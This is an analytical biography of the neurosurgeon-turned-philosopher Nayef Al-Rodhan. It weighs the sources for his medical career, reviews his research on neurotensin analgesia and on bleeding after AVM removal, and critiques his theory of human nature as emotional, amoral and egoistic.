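# Nayef Al-Rodhan: A Career from Neurosurgery to Philosophy and Geopolitics

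## Medical training and hospital posts

Nayef Al-Rodhan (born 1959) is a Saudi neurosurgeon and neuroscientist who became a philosopher and a writer on international relations. From roughly 1984 to 2002, he trained as a brain surgeon and did laboratory research at hospitals in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Since then he has written about human nature, states and technology. He heads the geopolitics and global futures department of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss-based foundation that trains officials and studies security, and is an Honorary Fellow of St Antony's College, Oxford.

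Nearly all the public information about Al-Rodhan's medical career seems to come from Al-Rodhan himself. The fullest account is Sustainable History's *Biography*, a page on his own website, and most other profiles borrow from it or from a shorter text that probably has the same origin. The account may still be accurate, but five of these profiles agreeing is about as much evidence as one, and a detail from another source deserves more weight.

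### Sakaka, Newcastle and the Mayo Clinic

Al-Rodhan grew up in Sakaka, in the Al-Jouf region of north-western Saudi Arabia, and finished secondary school there in 1975. He then went to Britain to study medicine at Newcastle University. These dates and places come from Leaders MENA's *Nayef Al-Rodhan*, an admiring online profile that otherwise follows his own biography closely. The profile does not give the year of his degree. His next dated post began in 1984, nine years after he finished school, while a medical course usually takes about five years.

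Two details elsewhere make it credible that Al-Rodhan attended medical school at Newcastle. He names the neurologist John Walton, later Lord Walton of Detchant, as his mentor in medical school. Walton was a professor at Newcastle and dean of its medical school in the 1970s. The first item on Al-Rodhan's list of prizes is named after Sir James Spence, a Newcastle professor of child health.

Walton's influence is the best-described part of these years because Al-Rodhan has written about it. In *Navigating (Living) Philosophy* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he calls Walton "an inspiring mentor and talented bridge-builder". Walton encouraged him to take up neurosurgery and to keep an open mind towards philosophy, culture and the arts. Al-Rodhan also credits Walton with helping to steer his career in America and guiding him again when he moved towards philosophy.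 Al-Rodhan was recalling events from some forty years earlier, in an essay for young philosophers written after he had changed fields, so it's natural that Walton's advice about philosophy stands out.

Most profiles list his medical degree as an MD. British universities award new doctors bachelor's degrees and reserve the MD for later research, so "MD" is probably the American equivalent of the degree he earned at Newcastle.

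A residency is a paid job in which a qualified doctor spends several years learning a specialty by treating patients under senior colleagues. Al-Rodhan did his first residency in the neurosurgery department of King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Saudi Arabia, from 1984 to 1986. Leaders MENA is again the only source for the dates. Neither his website nor *Professor Nayef Al-Rodhan*, his St Antony's College profile, mentions the hospital.

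He then trained in neurosurgery at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. The programme now lasts seven years, in a hospital that handles more than 5,000 surgical cases a year, according to Residency Advisor's applicant guide, *Mayo Clinic College of Medicine and Science (Rochester) Program*. Doximity's directory entry, *Mayo Clinic College of Medicine and Science (Rochester)*, lists laboratory and clinical research, operating, preparation for written and oral board examinations, and the option of an advanced degree during the residency. The programme may have differed in the 1980s, but this pattern fits Al-Rodhan's own account: he did research during his training, took a doctorate in 1988 and left for Yale in 1993. If he arrived in 1986, straight from King Faisal, he spent seven years at Mayo. No profile gives the year he arrived or mentions whether he took the board examinations.

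Al-Rodhan rose to chief resident, a senior trainee, usually in the last year of training, who organises the other residents' work and operates with the most independence of any trainee. The post carries real responsibility, but many surgeons hold it during their training, and it is not the same as heading a department.

Al-Rodhan's doctoral thesis in pharmacology was titled *Characterization of Opioid and Neurotensin Receptor Subtypes in the Brain with Respect to Antinociception* (the damping of pain signals). Sustainable History mentions the degree in the same paragraph as the Mayo training but doesn't name the university that awarded it. Libraries normally keep and catalogue doctoral theses, so this claim should be easier to check than most of the others.

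Al-Rodhan names Thoralf Sundt, David Piepgras (spelled "Piepgrass" on his website) and Patrick Kelly as his influences at Mayo. Sundt headed neurosurgery there from 1980 to 1992 and Piepgras from 1992 to 2004, according to *Mayo Clinic* by Neurosurgen, a non-profit project that traces who trained whom in neurosurgery. The clinic's own *Department and Faculty* also lists both men as department heads. Those dates fit Al-Rodhan's time at Mayo, but stronger evidence that he worked with Sundt and Piepgras is that they co-authored his 1993 paper on bleeding after brain surgery.

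Neurosurgen also has a list of Mayo's neurosurgery graduates. Al-Rodhan isn't on it, but the list is too unreliable for his absence to prove anything. It has no graduates for 2022 or 2023, enters one surgeon twice under two spellings, and dates two graduations to the 1830s, before the clinic existed.

### Yale and Boston

In 1993 Al-Rodhan went to Yale's medical school for a fellowship under Dennis Spencer that combined epilepsy surgery with molecular neuroscience. A fellowship is further training in one narrow part of a specialty, which some surgeons take after residency. Epilepsy surgeons operate on patients whose seizures drugs don't control, and typically remove or disconnect the part of the brain where the seizures start.

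In his biography, "fellowship" can also mean an award that supports training, since he went to Yale "on a fellowship from the Congress of Neurological Surgeons", an American professional society. The society now offers a similar award, the Christopher C. Getch Fellowship, which helps neurosurgeons who have finished residency get advanced training, according to *Notable Achievements*, a page from OHSU, Oregon's medical university. It is unclear whether this fellowship descends from the 1993 award.

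In 1994 he took another fellowship, in the neurosurgery department of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, a teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School. Nicholas Zervas headed the department from 1977 to 2000, according to Medical Exchange Club's *Nicholas T. Zervas, MD*. Al-Rodhan worked there on neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules that nerve cells use as signals), molecular genetics and the regrowth of nerve cells. In 1995 Harvard Medical School appointed him to its faculty. Doctors and scientists at its teaching hospitals often hold such appointments, at ranks from instructor to full professor, but his biography doesn't give his rank.

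His largest claims from Boston concern what he founded. One is that he set up a neurotechnology programme with the cardiologist James E. Muller. Neurotechnology covers devices and methods that record from the nervous system or act on it, such as implanted electrodes. The biography lists no projects, staff, budget, results, or start or end date for the programme, so it is hard to tell what it did.

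Wikipedia's article on Al-Rodhan cites Cimit, an organisation that began by funding and coordinating health-technology projects and now supervises them from start to finish. Cimit's *Our Initiatives* lists the Harvard neurologist Steven Schachter as director of neurotechnology. By its own account, Cimit has been working for more than 25 years, so it could plausibly have housed a neurotechnology programme in the late 1990s, but the page doesn't mention Al-Rodhan or any early programme of that kind.

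According to his biography, Al-Rodhan also founded the Laboratories for Cellular Neurosurgery and Neurosurgical Technology at the hospital with the neurosurgeon Robert Martuza. The biography doesn't say when. Martuza trained at Massachusetts General, was chair at Georgetown University from 1993 to 2000, and returned to Boston as chief from 2000 to 2017, according to Neurosurgen's *Robert L. Martuza*. He had already left for Georgetown when Al-Rodhan arrived in Boston in 1994. They could have planned a laboratory at a distance, but they much more likely founded it in or after 2000, when Martuza was in charge of the department.

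The biography mentions the faculty post, the programme and the laboratories in the same paragraph, so a quick reader will date all three to about 1995. Saudipedia's *Nayef al-Rodhan* (2024), an entry in a Saudi online encyclopaedia, gives the same impression. If the laboratories date from about 2000, Al-Rodhan was still setting them up in a neurosurgery department only two years before he turned to philosophy and geopolitics, which his biography dates to 2002.

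St Antony's College adds that he "headed Translational Research" at the hospital, which means applying laboratory findings to treatment. His website doesn't mention this role. The college also mentions only one laboratory, while the website mentions several. A hospital report from those years would resolve these small differences, but so far the account rests on his own description.

### A Nobel Prize that Muller did not win

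Sustainable History incorrectly describes Muller as a "Nobel Prize winner". The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 1985 Peace Prize to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, an organisation of doctors that Muller had co-founded, and not to Muller himself. He has a fair claim to a share in the organisation's work, but the prize had nothing to do with neurotechnology.

The slip shows which sources have copied from others. Leaders MENA repeats it. Saudipedia adds to it by naming "Nobel laureates James E. Muller and Robert Martuza" as Al-Rodhan's co-founders of the programme, although Martuza has no Nobel Prize of any kind. The same entry gives the subject of the thesis as "opioid discrimination" instead of opioid receptors, apparently because the phrase was translated into Arabic and back.

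The shorter text can also be traced by its spelling. The St Antony's College profile and one on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, share whole sentences about his training and prizes. Both have "American Association of Neurological Surgeon Prize" instead of "Surgeons", and both spell another award "Meninger" where his website has "Menninger". The Conversation's profile must be the earlier one, since it credits him with 21 books and the college's with 25. BBVA OpenMind's *Nayef Al-Rodhan*, an author page from a Spanish bank's publishing project, has almost the same sentences about Mayo, Yale and Harvard.

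Institutions usually ask a speaker or fellow for a biographical note and print what they get, and there is nothing improper in this. But it means a profile on an Oxford college's website is good evidence that the college made him a fellow and weak evidence of what happened in a Boston laboratory in the 1990s.

### The prizes

His website lists nine research awards, counting one prize he won twice. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons gave him its prize twice and its Young Investigator Prize once, and the Congress of Neurological Surgeons gave him its annual prizes for residents and for fellows. The other four are the Spence, Gibb, Farquhar-Murray and Menninger prizes. The website doesn't give the year of any award or the title of the work that won it.

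The prizes' names suggest that he won the Spence prize at Newcastle and later the resident prize at Mayo. The fellowship prize may well be the award with which he went to Yale in 1993, in which case the biography mentions it twice, as training funding and as an honour.

Of the nine, the resident prize is the easiest to assess. According to the abstract awards page on the CNS website, the Congress now gives its Resident Award for the outstanding abstract by a resident at its annual meeting. Residents submit a 300-word abstract and a 1,500-word manuscript, and the head of their department must certify that they had a significant role in the project. If the rules were similar around 1990, a national society chose his research over that of his fellow trainees. That is a good distinction for a young surgeon, and more informative than the rankings of later years. According to his profiles, for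 instance, he was "voted" one of the thirty most influential neuroscientists in the world in 2014, but they don't name the voters.

The awards are harder to confirm. The AANS's *Award Recipients* goes back to 1977, but it covers honours for senior figures, such as the Cushing Medal, and omits prizes for residents and young investigators, so Al-Rodhan's absence from it is unsurprising. Some departments do record such prizes. OHSU names a 2013 winner of the Congress's resident award and gives the title of his study on brain signals in voluntary movement. A similar entry from Mayo, with a year and a title, would be enough to confirm Al-Rodhan's.

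### When he stopped operating

The largest gap in the record is between 1995 and 2002. Sustainable History lists a career step for each year from 1993 to 1995, then nothing until 2002, by which time he had turned to philosophy and international relations. His next dated post, in Geneva, began in 2006.

No profile gives the year he last operated or the year he left Massachusetts General. It isn't clear that he operated much in Boston, because the biography lists only research, teaching rank and the founding of programmes there, and mentions no patients or post as a staff surgeon. He may have had both, since academic surgeons often divide their week between the operating theatre and the laboratory, and a short biography for readers of philosophy has little reason to mention a surgical caseload.

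His essay on the Blog of the APA comes closest to explaining when and why he left surgery. He writes there that he entered philosophy "as a man of science, scalpel in hand", which suggests that he was still a working surgeon at the time, but the phrase is figurative and he gives no date. He also describes a shift away from "academic neuroscience and clinical neurosurgery" and explains what drew him to philosophy. He doesn't say why he gave up surgery, though, and a surgeon can write philosophy without leaving the profession. On the published evidence, he could have stopped operating as early as 1994, when he went to Boston to study neuropeptides, or as late as 2002 or after.

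## Research on pain and on brain surgery

Al-Rodhan's research is much easier to check than his hospital posts because journals published it with dates, methods and his co-authors' names. Two papers he co-wrote during his years at the Mayo Clinic represent it best. The first, from 1991, is a study of pain in rats. The second, from 1993, proposes a reason why the brain sometimes swells or bleeds after an operation that seemed to succeed. Neurosurgeons still disagree about this explanation.

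### Neurotensin and pain relief

Neurotensin is a chain of thirteen amino acids that some nerve cells release as a signal. It also relieves pain. Al-Rodhan and his colleagues injected it into the brainstems of rats to find out how, and published the work in 1991 as *Structure-antinociceptive activity of neurotensin and some novel analogues in the periaqueductal gray*. The subject overlaps with Al-Rodhan's doctoral thesis. His co-authors were Kiyoko Kanba, Judith Gilbert, Elliott Richelson, Al Nelson, Michael Pfenning, Daniel McCormick, Tony Yaksh and Eric Larson.

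They chose the periaqueductal gray, a region around a narrow fluid channel in the midbrain, because it helps control how much pain gets through to the rest of the brain. According to *Targeting pain where it CouNts* (Chapman, Black and colleagues, 2026), researchers have known since 1969 that electrical stimulation there relieves pain. Nerve cells in the region send signals to the lower brainstem, where other cells relay them to the part of the spinal cord that receives pain messages from the body. When this pathway is active, it can weaken those messages before they travel up to the brain. The region is also rich in opioid receptors, the proteins on which morphine acts, so morphine was the obvious drug to compare with neurotensin.

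A rat can't describe its pain, so researchers usually apply heat to its tail or paw and time how long it takes to pull away. A longer delay suggests less pain. Researchers compare drugs by their ED50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect or, in some experiments, an effect in half the animals. A lower ED50 means a more potent drug.

Neurotensin's ED50 was 1.5 nanomoles, which made it twice as potent as morphine, molecule for molecule. But a neurotensin molecule weighs nearly six times as much as a morphine molecule, so by weight the rats needed more neurotensin (about 2.5 micrograms) than morphine (a little under 1 microgram). Counting molecules is the right method for studying receptors, but the result doesn't mean that neurotensin would make a painkiller twice as good as morphine. Potency is different from the most relief a drug can give, and neurotensin breaks down quickly in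 the bloodstream and doesn't cross from the blood into the brain.

Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, didn't stop neurotensin from relieving pain. If neurotensin had worked by triggering the brain's own opioids, naloxone should have cancelled the effect. Neurotensin therefore seemed to relieve pain by a separate route.

The team then asked which receptor was responsible. A signalling molecule can act on several receptors with different functions, and by 1991 researchers had cloned only one neurotensin receptor, in 1990. Al-Rodhan and colleagues therefore used an indirect method. They compared how well a set of analogues (versions of neurotensin with small changes to the chain) worked in different tests. If a single receptor controls two effects, a change to the molecule that weakens one effect should weaken the other too.

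For comparison, they used N1E-115 nerve-tumour cells, in which neurotensin raises the level of the internal messenger cyclic GMP. They also measured how tightly the compounds bound to those cells, to human brain tissue and to tissue from the rats' periaqueductal gray. The pattern for pain relief differed from all of these. They concluded that the results "suggest there exists a subtype" of neurotensin receptor that relieves pain.

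The mismatch with the periaqueductal gray is the most striking, since they had injected the compounds there. It would make sense if pain relief depended on a receptor that was rare there, or one that bound neurotensin too weakly for the binding test to detect. But enzymes in a living brain also destroy neurotensin, and they may destroy some analogues faster than others. A compound could then bind well in a dish but do little in a rat because it didn't last, so the cautious word "suggest" was appropriate.

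Researchers identified a second neurotensin receptor, NTS2, in 1996. It binds neurotensin less tightly than the first, NTS1. According to *Evidence for a role of NTS2 receptors in the modulation of tonic pain sensitivity* (2009), the earliest sign that NTS2 was involved in pain was that the pain relief from a group of neurotensin analogues didn't match their binding to NTS1. The 1991 paper used the same reasoning, but these analogues resisted breakdown, which avoids much of the problem with enzymes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Morphological evidence for a neurotensinergic periaqueductal gray-rostral ventromedial medulla-spinal dorsal horn*, also thought that neurotensin most likely relieved pain through NTS2.

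NTS1 also matters. In experiments that Chapman and colleagues review, drugs that imitate neurotensin made normal mice slower to react to heat but had no such effect on mice without NTS1. In a test of abdominal pain, however, neurotensin still worked in mice without NTS1. Studies of the periaqueductal gray also conflict. In one, a drug that blocks NTS1 stopped neurotensin from working there. In another, blocking NTS1 or NTS2 made no difference, which could mean another receptor is involved. So the 1991 team was right that neurotensin has more than one receptor in the nervous system, and probably right that the one known at the time couldn't explain everything. Thirty-five years later, nobody has settled which receptor neurotensin acts through in the region they studied.

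The answer matters for drug development. Unlike opioids, neurotensin isn't known to cause addiction or suppress breathing, but it can lower blood pressure and body temperature, apparently through NTS1. Some researchers are therefore trying to activate only NTS2. Others are working on compounds such as SBI-810, which changes how NTS1 responds and has relieved pain in mice without impairing their movement or blood flow. There is still very little evidence from people. One early trial of a neurotensin-like drug reported pain relief after spinal cord injury, but it had only four participants.

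The potency result has lasted better than most details of the study. *Diverse Roles of Neurotensin Agonists in the Central Nervous System* (2013), a review from Richelson's group, still cites it as evidence that neurotensin is more potent than morphine, molecule for molecule.

### Bleeding after a successful operation

The 1993 paper is about arteriovenous malformations (AVMs), tangles of blood vessels in which arteries run straight into veins with no capillaries between them. Capillaries normally slow the blood, so without them it flows through at high speed. An untreated AVM has a 2–4% chance of bleeding each year (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Quantitative hemodynamics of draining veins in brain arteriovenous malformation*). Surgeons often remove AVMs to prevent bleeding, but the brain around the operation site sometimes swells or bleeds afterwards.

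*Normal perfusion pressure breakthrough theory* (Rangel-Castilla, Spetzler and Nakaji, 2014) describes a typical case. Surgeons removed an arteriovenous malformation from a 20-year-old man, and scans showed that none of it remained and the brain looked normal. Three days later he had a severe headache, a seizure and a large haemorrhage next to the operation site. A year later he could walk with a cane.

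The older explanation is normal perfusion pressure breakthrough, which Robert Spetzler and colleagues proposed in 1978. An AVM offers almost no resistance, so it draws blood away from the normal brain around it. Pressure in the arteries that feed it can be about half the pressure in the rest of the body. Small vessels nearby widen as far as they can to keep the brain supplied, and after years of this they can no longer narrow to protect the capillaries beyond them. When the surgeon removes the AVM, blood flows into these vessels at normal pressure, and the capillaries leak or burst.

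According to this theory, too much blood arrives. Al-Rodhan and his co-authors, Thoralf Sundt, David Piepgras, Nichols, Rüfenacht and Stevens, proposed instead that too little blood drains out. They called this occlusive hyperemia, an excess of blood in a tissue (hyperemia) caused by a blockage.

Their theory has two parts. In the first, the arteries that used to feed the AVM have widened to carry a large flow, and after the operation most of that flow no longer has an outlet. Blood slows down or stagnates in these arteries and in their branches to normal brain. Tissue that was already short of blood then gets even less, and the resulting damage leads to swelling and bleeding.

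The other part concerns the veins that drain the normal brain next to the AVM. If one of them becomes blocked, blood keeps arriving but can't leave, so the tissue swells with blood, pressure rises, and flow in the arteries slows even more. The veins may have been narrow before the operation, years of fast flow may have damaged their lining, or blood may clot because it suddenly moves much more slowly. Slow arterial flow and blocked veins can make each other worse, but one claim could be true without the other.

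The choice between the theories affects treatment. If the danger is excess pressure, it makes sense to lower the patient's blood pressure and close off the AVM in stages so that the brain can adapt. If the danger is slow flow and clotting, lower blood pressure could make things worse. In a 1989 paper with Michael Morgan, Sundt had already argued against operating in stages, so doubts about the 1978 theory were probably familiar in the department before Al-Rodhan wrote about them.

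### The Mayo cases

The evidence came from 295 AVM operations at Mayo between 1970 and 1990. Al-Rodhan was still at school in Saudi Arabia when the series began, so the paper relied heavily on older surgeons' work.

After the operation, 34 of the 295 patients got worse. In 15 of them, the surgeons had not removed the whole AVM, and the remaining part could explain the decline. Of the other 19, about 6% of all the patients, whose decline had to be explained some other way, 14 had blocked venous drainage.

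Fourteen out of nineteen is a high proportion, and it was a good reason to take veins seriously. But a retrospective series like this one, which reviews old cases, can show how often a complication happened and reveal a pattern nobody had noticed; it is much worse at showing what caused the complication.

The most important missing comparison is with the 261 patients who did not get worse. If many of them also had blocked veins, the figure of 14 out of 19 would mean much less. This is plausible, since Rangel-Castilla and colleagues cite reports that 30% to 100% of people with AVMs have abnormal veins. Doctors also tend to order more scans for patients who are doing badly, which gives them more chances to find a blocked vein. Brain swelling can also squeeze veins shut, so in some patients it could have caused the blockage. Finally, blocked veins don't account for the other five patients who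 got worse.

The series gave the theory a plausible start. To test it, somebody had to measure what was happening in the tissue.

### Testing the two theories

In *Is stagnating flow in former feeding arteries an indication of cerebral hypoperfusion* (2001), Meyer, Urbach and colleagues directly tested whether slow flow in the former feeding arteries starves the brain. If it does, nearby tissue should contain less oxygen. They measured oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen) at the brain's surface in 52 patients before and after AVM removal. They then sorted the patients by how slowly blood moved through the former feeding arteries on X-ray images taken after surgery.

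| Flow in former feeding arteries | Patients | Average oxygen saturation after surgery | Average rise from before surgery (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 67.1% | 11.1 |
| Moderately stagnant | 17 | 67.5% | 14.6 |
| Very stagnant | 15 | 75.2% | 25.9 |

Tissue near the most stagnant arteries had the most oxygen, the opposite of what the theory predicted, and saturation tended to rise with the time that blood lingered in the arteries. One likely reason is that a widened artery can deliver enough blood even when the blood moves slowly. An artery that has doubled in diameter has four times the cross-sectional area, so it can deliver the same amount of blood at a quarter of the speed. An X-ray image shows how quickly the blood moves, but not how much reaches the tissue.

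This is strong evidence against the stagnant-artery part of the 1993 theory, but its implications for the blocked-vein part are less clear. Rangel-Castilla and colleagues think that it is evidence against both. Their view is reasonable, because blood trapped behind a blocked vein should lose more of its oxygen, and the tissue should show a lower reading. But Meyer and colleagues were testing the claim about arteries. They grouped patients by the state of the arteries and reported averages, which a few patients with blocked veins could easily have left almost unchanged. To test the vein claim, researchers would have to compare patients with and without blocked veins. The study therefore doesn't rule out the blocked-vein part, though it doesn't support it either.

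The rival theory is also open to doubt because it requires vessels near the AVM to lose autoregulation, the ability to keep blood flow steady when blood pressure changes. In 1993, the year of the Mayo paper, William Young and colleagues tested this by raising patients' blood pressure after AVM removal. Blood flow in the brain did not rise with it, even in patients who later had swelling or bleeding, so autoregulation seemed intact. Young's later work suggested that vessels near an AVM adapt to low pressure without losing control of blood flow.

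Some evidence does support the 1978 theory. In a 1997 study of 35 patients, only two had vessels that failed to respond to tests before surgery, and both later had swelling and bleeding, as the theory would predict. Two patients are too few to prove much. Lost autoregulation may be rare and dangerous, in which case most patients would test normal and the theory would still explain some of the worst outcomes.

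Sekhon, Morgan and Spence (1997), in *Normal perfusion pressure breakthrough: the role of capillaries*, looked for an explanation in the capillaries instead. Work on rats suggests that years of poor blood supply cause new capillaries to grow near an AVM, some of which lack part of their normal outer support. These weak capillaries could burst under extra pressure, whether from too much blood arriving or too little leaving.

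Reviewers have mostly stopped choosing between the two theories. Zacharia, Bruce and colleagues (2012), in *Occlusive Hyperemia Versus Normal Perfusion Pressure Breakthrough after Treatment of Cranial Arteriovenous Malformations*, conclude that the theories are probably compatible and may describe different points on a spectrum. Rangel-Castilla and colleagues criticize both theories but call them "related and complementary." Their co-authors included Spetzler, who proposed the rival 1978 theory. They also advise surgeons to keep blood pressure normal after the operation and warn that lowering it may do harm, a change from the 1978 advice.

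The two theories could both be right, since different patients plausibly bleed for different reasons. This is hard to test because almost any case will fit one theory or the other. Doctors still have no reliable way to tell which process is under way in a particular patient.

### Recent uses of the theory

Ma and colleagues write that the 1993 theory offers "convincing evidence" that blocked veins contribute to bleeding. That claim is too strong for a theory based on 19 patients without a proper comparison group. They also apply the theory to a different problem, bleeding from AVMs that have not been operated on. Using computer models of blood flow in 11 patients, they found higher pressure in the draining veins of AVMs that had bled. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about 25 pascals (0.2 millimetres of mercury). Normal arterial blood pressure is several hundred times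 higher.

Many doctors still start with the older theory, from 1978. OpenAnesthesia's *cerebral arteriovenous malformations*, a teaching page for anaesthetists, explains bleeding after AVM removal by lost autoregulation and recommends low-normal blood pressure. *Late Intracerebral Hemorrhage After Successful Endovascular Closure of a Carotid-Cavernous Fistula* (Uscamaita, García Pla and colleagues, 2025) also relies mainly on the 1978 theory. It describes a woman who bled twelve days after doctors closed a different kind of abnormal connection between an artery and a vein. A scan of her veins was normal, which gave some reason to favour that explanation.

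*Preservation of Non-nidal Medial Veins During Microsurgical Resection of Cerebral Arteriovenous Malformations* (Rahman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't cite the 1993 paper, but its method follows the same logic. In 16 AVM operations, the surgeons took care to spare the veins that drained normal brain, and none of the patients had delayed bleeding or brain damage from blocked veins. Rahman, Khan and colleagues note that without a comparison group, they can't say whether sparing the veins made the difference. The complication affected about 6% of patients in the Mayo series, so a group of 16 would have a good chance of avoiding it anyway.

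### Two papers on the history of surgery

Al-Rodhan also wrote about medical history during his training. In 1986, the last year of his residency at King Faisal, he and the neurosurgeon John Fox published *Al-Zahrawi and Arabian neurosurgery, 936–1013 AD*. Al-Zahrawi, known in Latin as Albucasis, was a surgeon in Muslim Spain. The last part of his thirty-part medical encyclopaedia covers surgery, including the treatment of skull fractures, and contains drawings of his instruments. European surgeons used a Latin translation of it for centuries.

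The paper is an early sign of a lasting interest. Al-Rodhan later edited a book on the Arab-Islamic world's contribution to the rise of the West, and Al-Zahrawi is a good example of that contribution. Al-Rodhan wrote this short article as a trainee, some sixteen years before he turned to philosophy and geopolitics, and it isn't evidence that he was already planning that change.

In 1990 Al-Rodhan and the neurosurgeon Edward Laws published *Meningioma: a historical study of the tumor and its surgical management*. A meningioma is a tumour, usually benign, that grows from the membranes around the brain. It can thicken the skull above it, so ancient skulls may preserve traces of the disease. The American surgeon Harvey Cushing gave it its modern name in 1922. Surgeons often write histories of the conditions they treat, and this paper is less obviously connected to Al-Rodhan's later books than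 the one on Al-Zahrawi is.

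## From brain science to a theory of human nature and of states

Sustainable History dates Al-Rodhan's change of field to 2002, but he traces the interest behind it to his teens. In his essay on the Blog of the APA, he recalls that reading Bertrand Russell, Kant, John Rawls, Averroes, Hobbes and Locke as an adolescent gave him his first ideas about human nature and global justice. He writes that science and medicine satisfied many of his colleagues, but that his "boundless curiosity about the human condition" took him elsewhere. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Nayef Al-Rodhan* (2018), he describes himself as a disciplined undergraduate who was "often scattered because I had too many intellectual interests".

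He also gives a practical reason, which is that governments work better when they take account of how the brain works. He says his upbringing and his years as a neurosurgeon made him want to understand how fragile and malleable human nature is. Surgery could easily prompt this interest, since a tumour or injury in the frontal lobes can change someone's personality. But he doesn't describe any of his own patients, and the evidence for his theories comes from other people's research, not from his laboratory work on pain.

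His new field was neurophilosophy, which uses findings about the brain to address philosophical questions. The name comes from a 1986 book by the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote mainly about the mind and knowledge. Al-Rodhan applied the approach to politics. He published his theory of states in 2007, a year before the theory of human nature on which it depends.

### Emotional amoral egoism

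In *Emotional Amoral Egoism*, first published in 2008 and revised in 2021, Al-Rodhan argues that all human beings are emotional, amoral and egoistic, and that their surroundings largely determine whether they behave well. He rejects both Hobbes's view that people are driven by self-preservation and need laws to restrain them, and Rousseau's view that people are naturally good and are corrupted by society.

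Al-Rodhan's evidence for the importance of emotion starts with fear. If a rat repeatedly hears a tone just before a mild shock, it soon freezes at the tone alone. This learning depends on the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure in the temporal lobe. In the amygdala's lateral nucleus, connections between nerve cells change, linking a harmless signal to a threat. In *A Neuro-Philosophy of Human Nature*, on the Blog of the APA, Al-Rodhan treats this as a sign of how much survival depends on emotion.

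He also cites Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After surgeons removed a brain tumour, Elliot still had a high IQ but had lost much of his capacity for emotion. He could no longer make decisions, and his work and family life fell apart.

These findings are good evidence that emotion plays a part in thinking. They don't prove Al-Rodhan's claim that people are "far more emotional than rational", because that would require a way to measure one against the other. Elliot's case makes the comparison harder, since feeling too little led him to choose badly. Al-Rodhan also mentions experiments in which people seem to decide before they are aware of deciding, but most of these involve trivial choices, such as when to press a button.

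In the opening of the revised edition of *Emotional Amoral Egoism* (Lutterworth Press, 2021), Al-Rodhan explains that most people care about right and wrong and can make moral judgements. He calls them "amoral" because they have no inborn understanding of good and evil and because their judgements shift with circumstances. Either claim could be true without the other. People could have an inborn moral sense that weakens under pressure, or they could learn a moral code from their parents and apply it the same way in every situation.

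Egoism, the third trait, begins with a strong drive for self-preservation, which Al-Rodhan argues evolution must have given people. He therefore calls the newborn mind a "predisposed tabula rasa", meaning a blank slate, as Locke had it, except for an inborn drive to survive. Fear learning fits this idea well, because people are born able to learn fear but must learn most of what to fear.

The evolutionary argument is weaker than it looks, because natural selection favours genes that leave copies of themselves, and a parent who takes risks for a child may leave more copies than one who doesn't. Al-Rodhan discusses kin selection and whether genes are selfish or altruistic in the 2008 edition, but he still writes that some self-interest probably lies behind any act, however selfless it looks. He also extends egoism to include life goals and the chance to express one's authentic self. It is hard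 to think of behaviour that would count against a claim this broad, since even someone who dies for a political cause could count as an egoist.

### Stress, apes and infants

Al-Rodhan's main evidence for amorality is research on stress. Long-term stress shrinks parts of the brain involved in setting and pursuing goals, including part of the prefrontal cortex. People under stress tend to prefer a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Some studies have linked stress to more self-centred moral choices and to fewer "utilitarian" ones, such as harming one person to save several.

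As Al-Rodhan acknowledges, some of this research instead suggests that stress can make people more trusting and helpful, perhaps because cooperation offers protection. And a person who refuses to sacrifice one life for five may be following a strict moral rule rather than ignoring morality.

In *Who Are We* (2015), Al-Rodhan explicitly moves from how stress affects people to what they are born with. He argues that if morality were innate, it would develop equally well in "the most harrowing and most stable social circumstances". Since it doesn't, he concludes that it can't be innate.

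This doesn't follow. Height is strongly inherited, but underfed children grow up shorter. Stress also impairs memory, as Al-Rodhan himself notes, but that doesn't mean people are born without the capacity to remember. The adults in stress experiments have had decades of upbringing, so we can learn very little about the minds they were born with from a change in their choices. The research does support his more modest claim that fear and deprivation make decent behaviour less reliable.

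The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that morality grew out of the social life of our ancestors. He called the opposing view, that morality is a thin cover over a selfish nature, "veneer theory". In his account, humans descend from animals that already lived in groups, so they were never solitary creatures who later agreed to live together. The severity of solitary confinement as a punishment is one sign of how deeply they need company. De Waal also studied behaviour such as chimpanzees comforting the losers of fights, and saw this kind of empathy as one building block of morality.

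Al-Rodhan comes closer to this than his vocabulary suggests. In the 2021 Lutterworth Press edition, he concedes that people have "some innate pro-social emotions, such as empathy and sympathy". He denies that these amount to an inborn "moral grammar", partly because people feel them more strongly for their own group. But that only suggests that the inborn tendency is narrow. So he and de Waal disagree mostly about whether empathy is part of morality or only raw material for it.

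He is inconsistent about the concession. In the same passage he describes self-interest as "lurking beneath the veneer of altruism", which is very close to the view de Waal attacked. Two years later he wrote that morality, altruism and pro-social behaviour "are not ingrained in human nature".

Studies of infants should be better evidence of what people are born with than studies of stressed adults. In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the babies were allowed to reach for one of the two characters, 26 of 28 chose the helper. Many people took this as a sign that moral judgement starts before children can talk.

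In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported a much larger study that didn't find the same preference. It included 567 infants, aged about five to ten months, in 37 laboratories. About 49% of those who saw the helper and the hinderer chose the helper, which is what chance would produce.

This removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence against Al-Rodhan, but it doesn't show that he is right. Babies may prefer helpers in other experiments, or start to do so later. An inborn trait doesn't have to appear by six months. Puberty, for example, is inborn but begins years after birth. Whether people are born with any moral sense is still an open question, and the brain research Al-Rodhan cites doesn't settle it.

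### The Neuro P5

Al-Rodhan argues that the brain is built to seek rewarding feelings and that people pursue them mainly through five motives, which he calls the Neuro P5. He later applied the same five motives to states, most fully in *Symbiotic Realism* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Political Science*.

| Motive | In a person | In a state |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Personal or political control | Influence over other states |
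| Profit | Money and other material gains | Colonies, oil, land |
| Pleasure | Physical, sensual and artistic enjoyment | Policies that fit national values, such as personal liberty |
| Pride | Status and self-regard | Prestige, as in the space race |
| Permanency | A long life and a lasting legacy | National survival and collective memory |

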